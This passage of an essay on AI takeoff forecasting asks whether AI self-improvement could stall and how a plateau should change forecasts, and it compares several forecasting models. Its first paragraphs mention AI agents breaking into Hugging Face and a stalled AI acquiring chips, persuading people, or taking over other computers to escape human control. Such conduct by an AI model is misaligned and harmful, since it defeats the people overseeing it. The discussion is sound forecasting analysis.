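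The nanotechnology example is speculative, but the general point has some support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a company whose models could not yet run its research without people. A system that has stalled at AI research may still be very good at breaking into computers. People can also keep making a stalled system more capable by hand, in which case the danger from it keeps rising after its self-improvement has stopped.

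If AI stalls at about human level, the danger comes largely from the number of copies. If a laboratory ran 10,000 copies of an AI researcher and each worked five times as fast as a person, they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work during a six-month stall. None of that work would make the AI better at AI research, but it could go into medicine, safety or weapons. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* considers the case where adding data and computing power no longer makes such an AI much more intelligent very quickly. Yudkowsky came to find it more plausible that AI could stay at an interesting level short of superintelligence for a while before a takeoff began, though he doubted that this would help.

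A long stall at human level would help somewhat by giving people time to find out how such systems behave, and they could still understand most of what they found. A stall far above that level would be much less useful. The system might be able to obtain chips or persuade people to help it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the AI that takes over other computers, so people would no longer fully control how long the stall lasted.

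### How far a plateau should move a forecast

Suppose the best models stop getting better at AI research, and that neither a saturated benchmark nor a halt explains it. A forecaster had given a 10% chance to a stall at about this time. Healthy progress also has lulls, and the forecaster thinks that a healthy loop would go three months without a visible gain 20% of the time and six months 4% of the time. A stalled loop would always do so. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a stall after three flat months is

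$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 36\%$$

After six flat months, the forecaster's probability that the system has stalled is 74%. That is a large increase, but the forecast of an eventual takeoff should change less. If the forecaster gives a takeoff within ten years an 80% chance without a stall and a 50% chance with one, the overall forecast starts at 77% and falls to 69% after three flat months and 58% after six. Certainty about the stall would lower it only to 50%, because people might restart the system.

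The second number matters more than the first. Someone who thought a stalled system had only a 10% chance of going on to a takeoff in those ten years would lower their forecast from 73% to 29% after the same six months. Two people can therefore agree that a plateau is a stall and still reasonably make very different forecasts, because they disagree about how likely a restart is.

If stalls share a cause, a first stall is also evidence that later ones are more likely. In the second row of the table, where half of systems are fragile, a system that stalls at its first doubling has a 90% chance of being fragile, and its chance of stalling at the next doubling rises from 10% to about 16%. Five doublings without a stall would instead lower that chance to about 7%. But the AI would have to achieve those five doublings mostly by itself, and people have done much of the important work behind today's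 steady progress.

The same problem affects a common argument from history. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project writes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that one supposed limitation of AI after another has been overcome in the past ten years. He finds learning on the job and learning from little data especially plausible as remaining limitations, though he isn't sure that AI needs either to speed up research dramatically. This record is good evidence that a plateau won't last when researchers are working on it, which supports high odds of a restart. But people overcame those limitations, so the record is weak evidence that a system working alone would get past a plateau.

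Progress can also fall short of a forecast without plateauing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of a rapid takeoff. At that pace, a takeoff predicted to take one year would finish a few months late at most.

### Whether forecasting models include stalls

The leading models allow for a takeoff that gradually slows, but they generally don't allow for one that stops at an obstacle and can't continue without human help.

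The AI Futures model has three stages. AI first takes over all coding, then reaches the research taste of the best human researcher (skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results), and finally improves itself without people. Whether growth then speeds up depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling can be quicker than the last. Otherwise, the intelligence explosion can fizzle out, delaying superintelligence until more computing power is available.

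A fizzle of this kind is similar to a stall caused by exhausted returns. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, more computing power also gets the process going again. The model doesn't treat a shortage of data separately. Mainly to account for possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model, Eli Lifland, another member of the group, used his judgement to move his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. He gave a 10% chance that this automation would happen after 2085, which allows for very long delays before AI could take over its own research.

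Lifland adjusted the forecast for the takeoff itself in the other direction. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of full automation of coding, and he raised it to 60%. One of his main reasons was that AI would also automate chip design, chip production and other parts of the economy. He expects this to keep many takeoffs going when better research taste alone isn't enough. This assumes that wider automation can restart a stalled takeoff, and it accounts for a good part of the 17-point increase. New chip factories would help much less if a missing idea or bad judgement caused the stall.

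Tom Davidson's models have a similar limitation. His earlier one, the Full Takeoff Model, divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective computing power it takes to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. His later work with colleagues, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes it, starts with AI that does research as well as people and tracks its efficiency. Both build on the economists' equations, so growth in them can slow greatly but never stop. To represent a complete stop, Davidson would have to add tasks that the AI can't do with any amount of computing power, and specify when people would solve them.

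METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) avoids the issue in another way. In its model, AI approaches but never reaches full automation of AI research, so people always do a little of the work and the loop never has to run without them. METR presents the model as a forecast of when research becomes almost fully automated, not of the takeoff afterwards.

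The AI Futures forecasts of August 2026 are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any decision to stop or to leave a stalled system alone. Anyone using such a forecast has to account for the chance of a halt. If a takeoff within three years has a 60% chance when nobody holds back, and there is a 20% chance that people would stop it for at least that long, the chance of a takeoff in that period falls to 48%.
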